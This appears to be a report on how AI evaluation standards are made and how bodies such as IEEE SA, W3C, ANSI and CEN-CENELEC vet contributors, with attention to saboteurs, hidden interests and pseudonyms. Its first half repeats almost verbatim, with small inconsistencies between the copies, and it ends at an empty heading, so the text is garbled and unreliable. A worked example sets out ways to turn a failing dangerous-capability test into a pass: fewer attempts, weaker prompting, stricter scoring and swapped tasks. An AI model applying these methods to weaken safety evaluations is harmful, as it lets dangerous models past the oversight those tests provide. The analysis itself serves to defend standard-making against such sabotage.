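# Vetting contributors to AI evaluation and safety standards: sabotage, hidden interests and pseudonymous participation

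## How AI evaluation standards are made and what a saboteur could change

An AI evaluation standard is a document that specifies how to test an AI system, how to score the results, or what result counts as safe enough. Committees, government institutes and industry groups write these documents, and regulators, buyers and AI developers rely on them. Most of the writers represent an employer, a client or a government, and the bodies they join differ in how closely they vet them. Vetting means checking a person's identity, affiliation (the employer, client or sponsor behind them), financial interests and sometimes security background, before or during participation. How much vetting this work needs, and whether it can include people whom nobody can identify, depends partly on how a standard is made and how much a single participant can change.

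### Who writes the standards

In the narrow sense, a standard is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". This definition comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) follows it, according to its *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024). Formal committees work to that definition. ISO and IEC have a joint committee for AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. According to NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, its projects include a series on testing AI (ISO/IEC 42119), with two parts on red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up a counterpart, JTC 21, in 2021. The IEEE, an engineers' association, is preparing criteria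 for evaluating large language models.

Government institutes publish guidance and run tests. In the United States, NIST does both with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates American and foreign models and makes voluntary agreements with developers for access before release. NIST distinguishes its voluntary guidelines from formal standards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to a network of institutes from nine countries and the EU. In 2026 the network finished its first best-practice guide, written for outside organisations that test AI systems (AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

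Consortia and evaluator groups also produce benchmarks and standards. MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium, builds benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has its own standard, AEF-1. Such documents formally rank below an ISO standard, but in practice they often serve much the same purpose, according to Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, which draws on interviews with 50 AI standards experts.

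Different kinds of bodies also use each other's work. Two parts of the ISO/IEC testing series cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples, though this doesn't oblige anyone to use them, and the consortium is helping to write a further part on what makes a benchmark good. NIST is trying out "zero drafts", for which it picks a topic, publishes an outline and then a draft, takes comments along the way, and submits the text to a standards body at an advanced stage. Testing and evaluation was one of the first four topics it offered. Roberts and Ziosi note that many European AI standards derive from ISO/IEC ones. Someone who wanted to weaken a European test might therefore be able to do so by joining the consortium or contributing to an early NIST draft, without sitting on the European committee.

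### One document from request to legal force

EN 18286 is a European quality management standard for companies that supply AI systems. It covers how a company organises and documents its work and is not itself a test. It is the first standard for the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, to complete the standard-making process, and others are following.

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume the company complies with the law. Under the Commission's request for the AI standards, the presumption applies only to the legal requirements covered by the cited standard, or by the cited part of it.

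The European Commission described the steps in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a first request in 2023 and an amended one in 2025. Whoever writes the request chooses the subject and the legal requirements to cover. The Commission had also considered using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management, but rejected it mainly because its concept of risk differs from the Act's.

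Working Group 2 of JTC 21 was responsible for drafting *prEN 18286*, according to CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for the draft. The editor and the convenor have more influence than anyone else in a working group. The editor keeps the text, turns discussion into wording and proposes an answer to each comment. The convenor runs the meetings and judges when the group has agreed. Neither can simply overrule the other experts, but most experts react to the wording they are given, and the editor chooses that wording. Working Group 2's convenor comes from Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms. Seven Commission officials followed JTC 21 as observers, who advise on the law but do not vote or draft.

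The draft then goes to the national standards bodies for enquiry. Any interested party can comment, but only the national bodies vote. A second, formal vote normally follows. In October 2025, with the AI standards running late, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote if the enquiry result was positive. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The measure is exceptional and temporary, but while it lasts it shifts power from commenters to drafters, because a weak clause that an outsider spots at the enquiry may be published before it is fixed.

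The enquiry on EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the finished standard, lists 11 June 2026 as the date formal approval closed, but does not show whether the members held a separate vote. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. National members must then adopt a European standard without alteration, a rule printed on the cover of drafts such as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). A weak clause that remains in the text at this point therefore becomes part of the national standard in every member country.

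The Commission makes the last check before a standard is cited. It had announced that its own staff would assess the AI standards using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, which requires that the text leave no room for arbitrary choices and that tests be reproducible and appropriate. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, though it says it has no power to interfere in the technical drafting so long as the legal conditions are met. It cited EN 18286, and the citation took effect on 14 October 2026. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, confirms that providers of high-risk AI systems who apply the standard are now presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. The duties themselves start later, on 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and law enforcement and on 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products, according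 to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Member states and the European Parliament can still object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

Outside this system, a standard gets its force from the market. Customers may demand a certificate, and governments may copy a standard into their rules. BSI, the British standards body, already sells a British edition of EN 18286. Its *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* lists customer and investor confidence among the selling points, though BSI has a commercial interest in saying so. The experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said few organisations have so far adopted international AI standards, so a saboteur's reward would vary greatly between standards.

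### How a fail becomes a pass

Suppose a standard contains a test of 100 dangerous tasks, and a model passes if it completes under 20% of them. Everything here is invented. The evaluator gives the model $k$ attempts at each task and counts the task as completed if at least one attempt works. If the model succeeds at task $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the expected share of completed tasks is

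$$S(k)=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

Suppose a model's chance of completing a task on a single attempt is $p=0.9$ for 10 easy tasks, $p=0.1$ for 30 hard tasks and $p=0$ for 60 impossible ones. With ten attempts at each task, it completes practically all of the easy tasks and about 65% of the hard ones, since $1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$. That is 29.5% of the whole set, so it clearly fails the 20% limit. The table shows the result after various changes that leave this limit the same.

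| Change to the test | Expected share completed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None (ten attempts, strong prompting) | 29.5% | fail |
| Three attempts per task | 18.1% | pass |
| One attempt per task | 12.0% | pass |
| Weaker prompting | 17.9% | pass |
| Stricter scoring, which strikes out 12 completed tasks | 17.5% | pass |
| 15 hard tasks swapped for impossible ones | 19.8% | pass |
| Five attempts per task | 22.3% | fail |
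| Stricter scoring, which strikes out 3 easy tasks | 26.5% | fail |
| Five attempts and the loss of 3 easy tasks | 19.3% | pass |

Weaker prompting here means that the evaluator gives the model poorer instructions and tools, which lowers its chance of success per attempt from 0.9 to 0.7 on the easy tasks and from 0.1 to 0.03 on the hard ones. The stricter scoring could be a rule that a run counts as a success only if the model finishes every step, including a harmless report at the end.

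These figures are averages. With three attempts, the model would still fail about three test runs in ten by chance, but with one attempt it would pass almost every time. Someone who wanted a dependable pass would therefore have to make the bigger, more noticeable change to one attempt. I think most evaluators would agree that the last three rows are more worrying, because neither change is enough alone and two different people could propose them.

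## How AI evaluation standards are made and what a saboteur could change

An AI evaluation standard is a document that specifies how to test an AI system, how to score the results, or what result counts as safe enough. Committees, government institutes and industry groups write these standards, and regulators, buyers and AI developers rely on them. The writers mostly represent an employer, a client or a government, and the bodies they join differ in how closely they check participants. Vetting means checking a person's identity, affiliation (the employer, client or sponsor behind them), financial interests and sometimes security background, before or during participation. How much vetting this work needs, and whether it can include people nobody can identify, depends partly on how a standard is made and how much a single participant can change.

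### Who writes the standards

In the narrow sense, a standard is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". This is the definition of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) follows it, according to its *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024). Formal committees work to this definition, including a joint ISO and IEC committee for AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its projects include a series on testing AI (ISO/IEC 42119), with two parts on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults, according to NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*. The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up the European counterpart, JTC 21, in 2021. The IEEE, an engineers' association, is preparing criteria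 for evaluating large language models, according to Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, which draws on interviews with 50 AI standards experts.

Government institutes publish guidance and run tests. In the United States, NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do both. CAISI evaluates American and foreign models and makes voluntary agreements with developers to get access to models before release. NIST distinguishes its voluntary guidelines from standards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to a network of institutes from nine countries and the EU. In 2026 the network finished its first best-practice guide, which is for outside organisations that test AI systems, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

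Consortia and evaluator groups also produce evaluation standards. MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium, builds benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has its own standard, AEF-1. Such documents formally rank below an ISO standard, but Roberts and Ziosi observe that they often serve much the same purpose.

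Work by one kind of body also ends up in another's documents. Two parts of the ISO/IEC testing series cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples, without requiring anyone to use them, and the consortium is helping to write a further part on what makes a benchmark good. NIST is trying out "zero drafts", in which it picks a topic, publishes an outline and then a draft, takes comments along the way, and submits the text to a standards body once it is at an advanced stage. Testing and evaluation was one of the first four topics it offered. Many European AI standards derive from ISO/IEC ones. Someone might therefore be able to weaken a European test by joining MLCommons or influencing an early draft, without sitting on the European committee.

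### One document from request to legal force

EN 18286 is a European standard on quality management for companies that supply AI systems. It covers how a company organises and documents its work, and is not itself a test. It is the first standard for the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, to complete the standard-making process, and others are following.

It belongs to a class called harmonised standards, which are European standards that CEN, CENELEC or their telecoms counterpart ETSI write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, the authorities presume that a company following it complies with the law. Under the Commission's request for the AI standards, this presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that the cited standard, or the cited part of it, covers.

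The European Commission described the steps in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a first request in 2023 and an amended one in 2025. Someone with power at this stage can choose the subject and the legal requirements to cover. The Commission had also considered using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management, but rejected it because its concept of risk and overall aim differ from the Act's.

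Working Group 2 of JTC 21 was responsible for drafting the standard, according to *prEN 18286*, CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for the draft. The editor and the convenor have the most influence in a working group. The editor holds the text, turns discussion into wording and proposes an answer to each comment. The convenor runs the meetings and judges when the group has agreed. Neither can simply overrule the other experts, but the editor has a large say in the wording that most experts react to. Working Group 2's convenor comes from Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms. Seven Commission officials followed JTC 21 as observers, who advise on the law but have no vote and do not draft.

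The draft then goes to enquiry, where the national standards bodies vote on it and other interested parties can comment but not vote. A second, formal vote normally follows. In October 2025, with the AI standards running late, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote if the enquiry was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version. This exceptional and temporary measure shifts power from commenters to drafters, because a weak clause that an outsider spots at the enquiry may be published anyway and corrected only in a later version.

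The enquiry on EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the finished standard, lists formal approval as closing on 11 June 2026 but does not show whether the members held a separate vote. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. National members must then adopt a European standard without alteration, a rule printed on the cover of drafts such as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). A weak clause still in the text at adoption therefore becomes part of a national standard in every member country.

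The Commission carries out the final review before a standard is cited. It had said that its own staff would review the AI standards, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC that requires the text to leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests to be reproducible and appropriate. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but by its own account it may not interfere in the technical content if the standard meets the legal conditions. It cited EN 18286 with effect from 14 October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, confirms that providers of high-risk AI systems who apply the standard are now presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. The duties themselves start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *EU AI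 Act News* (2026). Member states and the European Parliament can still object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

Outside this system, a standard gets much of its force from the market. For instance, customers may demand a certificate. BSI, the British standards body, already sells a British edition of EN 18286. BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* lists customer and investor confidence among the selling points, though BSI has a commercial interest in promoting the standard. The experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that few organisations so far take up international AI standards, so a saboteur's reward would vary greatly between standards.

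### How a fail becomes a pass

Suppose a standard contains a test of 100 dangerous tasks, and a model passes if it completes under 20% of them. (The test, the model and all the numbers are invented.) The evaluator gives the model $k$ attempts at each task and counts the task as completed if at least one attempt works. If the model succeeds at task $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the expected share of completed tasks is

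$$S(k)=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

Suppose 10 of the tasks are easy for the model ($p=0.9$), 30 are hard but possible ($p=0.1$) and 60 are impossible ($p=0$). With ten attempts, it completes nearly all of the easy tasks and about 65% of the hard ones, since $1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$. Its total is 29.5% of the whole set, so it fails, well above the 20% limit. The table shows the result after various changes that leave this limit the same.

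| Change to the test | Expected share completed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None (ten attempts, strong prompting) | 29.5% | fail |
| Three attempts per task | 18.1% | pass |
| One attempt per task | 12.0% | pass |
| Weaker prompting | 17.9% | pass |
| Stricter scoring that strikes out 12 completed tasks | 17.5% | pass |
| Impossible tasks in place of 15 hard ones | 19.8% | pass |
| Five attempts per task | 22.3% | fail |
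| Stricter scoring that strikes out 3 easy tasks | 26.5% | fail |
| Five attempts, and 3 easy tasks struck out | 19.3% | pass |

Weaker prompting here means that the evaluator gives the model poorer instructions and tools, which lowers its chance of success per attempt from 0.9 to 0.7 on the easy tasks and from 0.1 to 0.03 on the hard ones. Stricter scoring could count a run as a success only if the model finishes every step, including a harmless report at the end.

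These figures are averages. With three attempts, the model would still fail roughly three test runs in ten by chance. With one attempt, it would pass practically every time, so a saboteur who wanted a dependable pass would have to make this bigger and more noticeable change. The last three rows are perhaps more worrying, because neither change is enough alone and two different people could propose them.

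All of these settings are ordinary parts of evaluation practice. The guide from the institutes' network covers inference settings (how the evaluator runs the model), scoring criteria and elicitation, which AISI describes as the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Each change can also be defended, since fewer attempts cost less and strict scoring avoids false alarms. The Commission's requirement that tests be reproducible would not catch a reduction in attempts, because a test with three attempts is as reproducible as one with ten. A reviewer who knows how much the number of attempts matters might catch it by relying on the word "appropriate". The standard may not specify the number, however. Roberts and Ziosi argue that standards for advanced AI need more detailed technical specifications underneath them, and that newer, more agile institutions should write those.

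### Motives, identities and checks

Contributors with different motives could propose the cut from ten attempts to three in identical wording, and the harm would be the same if the drafting group accepted it. A member who knows the cut will let dangerous models through, wants that, and cites cost to hide it is committing covert sabotage. A consultant who sincerely believes the cost argument but is secretly paid by the developer of a model that is likely to fail has an undisclosed interest. An employee of that developer who makes the same case under the company's name is engaged in open advocacy. Someone with no stake who has misjudged the effect has made an honest error.

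A payment record can establish an undisclosed interest but not sabotage, which requires proof of intent. Open advocacy is legal and common in standards work. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, pressed for clear requirements in EN 18286 from the beginning. NIST lists American pre-eminence in AI standards among its goals.

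Participants also differ in how traceable they are. A named participant works under their real name. A pseudonymous participant works under a lasting assumed name, under which they can build a record of good or bad work, and a trusted party may or may not know who they are. An untraceable participant is one whose real identity nobody in the process can establish. These categories overlap, since someone whose pseudonym no trusted party can link to a real person is untraceable, and so is someone who uses an ordinary-looking name backed by forged papers.

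Anonymity towards the public is a separate issue. The experts on JTC 21 are identified by name and by the national body that appointed them, but the committee's online platform gives no other affiliation, and the Commission told the European Ombudsman that it held no documents with the experts' affiliations. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

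The Commission's own check on a finished standard is therefore a content review, which examines a contribution regardless of who made it. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards this way and found problems with the level of detail, the scope and how well the documents fit together. A content review could catch the cut to three attempts without anyone knowing who proposed it. Vetting could reveal the consultant's client, but it would do nothing about the honest error, and it would find the saboteur only if her past or connections gave her away.

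Outside reviewers cannot check the content of secret test items. Evaluators hold back some items so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. The Canadian AI safety institute, in an article that AISI summarises, also defends withholding hazardous chemical, biological and cyber material for fear of misuse. Whoever keeps those items could make the 15-task swap described in the table, and outside reviewers would see only the final percentage.

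## What the written rules require of participants

The consultant in the earlier example, who argues for fewer attempts while a developer secretly pays him, would break the rules of some standards bodies but not others. Some bodies ask every participant to name their employer and whoever pays them. Others let a national organisation or member company choose the participants, and ask the participants themselves for very little information. The rules also differ on who looks at the answers and what happens to someone who lies.

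### Declaring who pays

The IEEE has the most detailed rules on affiliation. Its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), requires every participant to declare their employer and all other affiliations. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws*, a person is affiliated with anyone who has supported or will support their participation with money or other resources. This includes anyone who asked for the participation or sponsored it indirectly. A confidentiality agreement does not exempt a participant from naming an affiliation, so the consultant would have to name the developer or not participate.

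Participants declare their affiliations when they join a technical area in IEEE SA's online system, sign in to a meeting or join a ballot. The minutes list everyone present with their affiliations. IEEE SA's guidance page *Disclosures of Affiliation* says these declarations are public information because all participants can read the minutes. For a consultant, the employer is usually the consulting firm and the affiliation is the client. A consultant with many clients has to judge honestly which of them materially support the participation. The guidance suggests that the consultant should declare a client if future work from that client probably depends on taking a position the client likes.

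Participants must also name the ultimate parent of their employer or client if they know that its ownership may be relevant, or if IEEE SA's committees ask. A parent is defined as an entity that controls more than half of the shares. A developer with a 40% stake in a consulting firm would not count as its parent, but the consultant would still have to declare the developer if it sponsored the work.

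IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* states that the participant's working group "should" review whether these declarations are adequate. A chair who learns of a doubtful declaration asks the participant to clarify it and, if that fails, tells the Standards Committee that supervises the project. The Standards Committee can refer the case to IEEE SA's conduct committee. The clauses on disclosure don't require anyone to compare a declaration with contracts, tax records or company filings.

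The *IEEE Standards Association Operations Manual* also lets companies that belong to IEEE SA request the names and email addresses of people who claim to work for them or to be affiliated with them. A company could then discover someone who had falsely claimed a connection to it. This would not expose the consultant, because the only company that could notice his missing declaration is the one paying him to keep quiet.

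A participant who omits an affiliation, or gives a materially false one, loses group membership or voting rights and may lose other rights across IEEE SA. The penalty can also extend to the participant's employer or client. Suspending someone from all participation requires a two-thirds vote of the Board of Governors members present, and the person has ten days to appeal.

The IEEE defines affiliation by who supports a person's participation. An engineer who pays her own way but owns shares in a developer could correctly declare that she represents herself. Her shareholding might still be covered by the IEEE's Code of Ethics, which participants must follow and which requires them to disclose conflicts of interest. But participants list their affiliations on the sign-in sheet, so her colleagues would probably not learn about her shares from it.

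The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, has a broader rule on interests. Its *Relation of Process Document to Patent Policy and Other Policies* (2023) requires anyone who takes a material part in the work to disclose significant relationships that others might reasonably see as a conflict of interest, and to keep the disclosure up to date. The examples include paid consulting for an organisation whose activity is relevant to W3C, any consulting paid in shares, and a seat on another organisation's board. The engineer's shares are not among these examples, but they would come under the general duty if they were large enough to look like a conflict. A newer edition took effect on 18 August 2025 (W3C, 2025), and the wording may have changed.

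W3C relies heavily on its member organisations to choose suitable people. Each member's official representative nominates participants and must vouch for their competence and their ability to act fairly. A member can send someone who is not its employee, but that person must disclose relevant affiliations to W3C's staff and the group. W3C's chief executive can turn down a nominee in exceptional circumstances, such as a conflict of interest, and can suspend or remove participants for serious or repeated violations.

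Experts who don't represent a member organisation can join by invitation. They sign W3C's *Invited Expert Agreement* (2023), which requires them to report changes of affiliation and possible conflicts, and to give information that is true and complete to the best of their knowledge. Either side can end the arrangement at its discretion, so W3C can remove an invited expert without proving that they lied, whereas IEEE SA must follow a procedure.

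### Limits on any one interest

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write American National Standards and sets minimum rules for them. Its distinctive rule is that each organisation must sort the voters on a standard into interest categories, and consider at least producers, users and a general-interest group (ANSI, 2025). By ANSI's traditional criteria, no category should have more than a third of the members for a safety standard, or a majority for any other standard. These limits are not absolute. If a group lacks balance, the organisation has to look for more participants from other categories, unless ANSI has approved a different formula for balance.

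Putting one member in the wrong category can change the result of a vote, as an invented example shows. Suppose a safety committee has 15 voting members, and five of them, exactly a third, work for AI developers. A text passes if two-thirds of those voting approve it, a threshold that ANSI gives as an example. If everyone votes, ten votes are enough, so the five developers cannot block a stricter test by themselves. But suppose the secretly paid consultant is one of the other ten, listed as a general-interest member. If he and the developers all vote against the test, it can get only nine votes and fails, even though the committee is still balanced according to its membership list.

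ANSI requires members who receive outside funding to disclose it, so that it can count towards their classification. Interested parties can also ask for each member's name, affiliation and interest category, but if an organisation holds the seat, they may get only its name and a point of contact. If a member serves as an individual, any sponsors must be listed, but only organisations that pay specifically for that person's standards work count as sponsors. A developer that pays a consultant a general retainer might therefore not appear on the list.

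The rules also don't require anyone to test for dominance unless an interested party alleges it in writing. Dominance means that one interest has so much influence that others don't get a fair hearing. To allege it, a party would need some reason to suspect the consultant, but the record would show a committee within the limits.

IEEE SA's Standards Committees must monitor groups for dominance without waiting for a complaint, and the default remedy is to merge the votes of everyone affiliated with the dominant party into one. In projects where the members are companies rather than individuals, each company's representative must also declare that the company is not knowingly paying another participant to influence the vote. In the example, an IEEE SA committee that knew of the payment could deal with the consultant's vote, but without a true declaration it would have to find out about it some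 other way.

Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021), in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, trace the rules on balance to competition law, international trade law, public procurement rules and standards bodies' own norms. They find that balance has no generally accepted definition and that standards bodies apply the idea very differently. A claim that a standard comes from a balanced committee therefore means little without the categories of members and the number in each.

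### National appointment and open participation

National standards bodies appoint most of the experts at CEN and CENELEC, whose committee drafted EN 18286. Certain European organisations, such as those for consumers and small firms, send observers. CEN and CENELEC's *Navigating Conflict and Building Consensus* (2026), a set of training slides for committee officers, lists about 90,000 experts and 34 member countries. It also says that the central office does not engage with national stakeholders or coordinate national input. Any vetting of a French expert is therefore mainly up to the French standards body.

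According to a privacy notice from CEN and CENELEC, the central office may hold each participant's name, contact details, national role, national body, stakeholder category and, in some cases, CV. A CV would show past employers, but not necessarily who is paying for the person's current standards work.

CEN and CENELEC's *Code of Conduct for delegates, experts and observers*, which is still taught in the 2026 slides, requires participants to work for the net benefit of the European community, act in good faith and avoid collusion. It does not require them to declare an employer, a client or a financial interest. The consultant might breach the duty of good faith by hiding his payment, but he would not be giving a false answer, because nobody would have asked him about it.

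The code also restricts what participants can reveal about one another. In its section on respect in meetings, participants commit to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" without prior consent when they use information they received that is not in the official minutes. This resembles the Chatham House rule, under which people may use what they hear at a meeting but may not attribute it.

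The clause does not stop participants from disclosing their own affiliation or using what is in the minutes. But it would affect a member who hears someone propose the cut to three attempts and wants to warn outsiders. If the minutes omit the exchange, she may describe the proposal, but she needs consent to say who made it or which company that person works for. The clause has no express exception for suspected misconduct, though the code includes an instruction to raise disputes promptly.

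The sanctions in the code are mild. If someone behaves improperly, the chair or convenor reminds them of the rules and, if it happens again, informs the body that appointed them. Any further step is up to that body, which may have failed to notice the problem when it chose the expert.

ISO works in much the same way. Under its procedural rules (the ISO/IEC Directives), national bodies and certain partner organisations appoint the experts in working groups. These experts act in a personal capacity and do not formally represent the body that appointed them. Knowing which body appointed an expert therefore reveals little about whose interests the expert has in mind.

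The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's basic protocols, has no members or national delegations. Anyone can join a mailing list and take part as an individual. The main disclosure duty concerns patents. Under the IETF's 2017 patent policy, RFC 8179, participants who make or discuss a proposal must disclose any patent they personally know of that may cover it and that belongs to them, their employer or their sponsor. The IETF publishes these disclosures. The policy does not require participants to say who pays them when no such patent exists.

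### Stricter regimes

Some bodies that advise on AI or test it have stricter rules. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of experts to support its enforcement, particularly on general-purpose AI models. Article 68 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires these experts to be independent of every provider of AI systems or models, so a developer's employee could not sit on the panel, although they could openly sit on JTC 21. Each expert must publicly declare their interests, and the Commission's AI Office must have procedures to manage conflicts of interest.

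NIST's AI consortium relies on contracts with organisations. When NIST set it up in 2023, it asked interested organisations to describe what they could contribute and then sign a cooperative research and development agreement. A contract gives NIST an identifiable partner that it can hold to the terms, but it primarily binds the organisation, which decides which of its people do the work.

Britain's AISI is part of the government and can apply security checks to its staff. In its job advertisements, it has required the government's baseline check, which covers identity, the right to work, recent employment and unspent criminal convictions. It has also preferred people eligible for a counter-terrorist check, and some posts need more. The Security Check, a higher level of clearance, includes a review of a person's finances and a search of Security Service records. These requirements apply to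 people who work at AISI, not to everyone who comments on its guidance.

The table compares the regimes.

| Body | What the participant must provide | Who checks | Is it public? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE SA | Employer and anyone supporting the participation | Working group, then supervising committees | Yes, through the minutes | Loss of membership or voting rights, possibly a wider ban |
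| W3C (2023 rules) | Relationships that could look like a conflict of interest | Nominating member vouches for competence and fairness; W3C can intervene | Varies by group | Suspension or removal |
| IETF | Known patents relevant to a proposal | No routine check | Yes | Sanctions up to loss of posting rights |
| ANSI | Affiliation or sponsors, and interest category | The accredited organisation | On request | None in the clauses on balance |
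| CEN and CENELEC | Appointment by a national body or partner organisation | Appointing body | No general register of employers | For misconduct, a reminder, then notice to the appointing body |
| ISO | Appointment by a national body or partner organisation | Appointing body | No public list of working-group experts | Largely up to the appointing body |
| EU scientific panel | Independence from AI providers and a declaration of interests | AI Office | Yes | None in Article 68 itself |
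| NIST consortium | A signed agreement with the organisation | NIST | Names of member organisations | Depends on the agreement |
| AISI (staff) | Identity, work history and criminal record, with deeper checks for some posts | Government vetting staff | No | Refusal or loss of clearance |

### What the rules were built to prevent

Patent rules are meant to prevent patent ambushes, in which a company helps write a standard without disclosing its patent on a technique the standard requires, then demands royalties once everyone depends on it. IEEE SA uses letters of assurance, in which a patent holder states its licensing position. The patent clauses of IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* allow one letter to cover all the essential patents a company has now or may acquire later. ANSI encourages participants to point out relevant patents. Once an ANSI-accredited organisation has notice of one,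 it must obtain either a statement that the holder has no essential patent or a promise to license it on fair terms.

W3C also tries to secure a patent commitment from outsiders before a working group uses their text. When someone outside the membership proposes a change to the group's files, an automatic tool flags the proposal and emails the contributor, the chairs and W3C staff, according to W3C's *Non participant commitment*. Someone with no patents who proposed three attempts instead of ten could truthfully give the patent commitment.

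The dominance rules are designed to stop a company from filling a group with its own people. Counting participants by employer works quite well against this, provided they declare their employers truthfully. But a saboteur may need only one seat, especially if it is the editor's. IEEE SA comes closest to recognising this problem. In projects with company members, it allows up to two people who represent no member to serve as technical editors and administrators, but bars them from making technical contributions. In practice, it can be hard to tell editing from a technical contribution, since changing "at least ten attempts" to "up to ten attempts" looks like a small change of wording but turns a minimum into a maximum.

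Other rules exist because of competition law. Standards meetings bring rivals together, and if they agree on prices or shut out a competitor, they and the standards body may face legal action. The CEN and CENELEC code obliges participants to follow a separate guide, *Competition law for participants in CEN-CENELEC activities* (2015). Such rules are aimed at agreements between companies, so they would not usually cover someone who acts alone to weaken a safety test and gains no commercial advantage from it.

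Suppose a saboteur has a real university job, declares it, holds no patents and receives no outside money. She would pass every disclosure and balance rule in the table that applies to standards committees. She would still be breaking the general conduct rules if anyone could show her intent. CEN and CENELEC require good faith, and IEEE SA can exclude people for unethical conduct that compromises its integrity. These rules let a body act once it has evidence, but they do not require it to look for that evidence.

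British security vetting policy lists involvement in sabotage, along with espionage and terrorism, among the things that can make someone unsuitable for sensitive work. It is the only regime in the table that addresses sabotage directly, though a first-time saboteur with a clean record could still pass.

### Whether a pseudonymous participant could join

None of the IEEE SA, ANSI or CEN-CENELEC clauses described above expressly bans pseudonyms. IEEE SA requires each participant to use a single account, so that its database has one entry per person. Someone who funds her own participation could use one account under a pseudonym, declare that she represents herself and comply with the letter of the affiliation clauses. If she has an employer, she must still name it. The employer could then ask IEEE SA who claims to work there and find a name it doesn't recognise.

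ANSI's minimum rules require individual members' names to be available on request but do not define a name as a legal name, and they state that contact information is not required. If an organisation holds the seat, the public record might omit the individual's name. However, the accredited organisations write their own procedures on top of these rules and could ask for more.

At CEN, CENELEC and ISO, the appointing body would decide whether someone could take part under an assumed name. The CEN-CENELEC code does not mention assumed names, so a national body could perhaps appoint someone whose identity it knew but kept from the committee. An untraceable participant would have to hide their identity from the national body as well as the committee. The IETF is probably the most open of all, since joining a mailing list takes little more than an email address and its patent duty applies whether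 or not a participant uses a legal name.

W3C's position is harder to establish. In 2019 Chris Wilson, writing from a Google address, told a pseudonymous participant that W3C's patent policy and contributor licence required real names, because W3C needs to know who has made which commitment. Another participant, quoted in *Re: Keep your word*, an email from the same thread, argued that people should expect real names to be required even if W3C does not say so. Both were giving their own reading of the rules. A signature under a pseudonym may well be legally binding, but a company that relied on the patent promise would have trouble enforcing it against someone it could not find. W3C could solve this by learning the person's identity and keeping it from the group. Invited experts must give complete and true information, which would probably rule out anyone who refused to identify themselves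 even to W3C.

The stricter regimes leave much less room for pseudonymous participation. The scientific panel's public declarations would be of little use without real names, and AISI cannot vet an employee whose identity it doesn't know. NIST needs an identifiable organisation to sign the consortium agreement, although a member organisation could conceivably send someone who used an assumed name.

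### Requirements and actual checks

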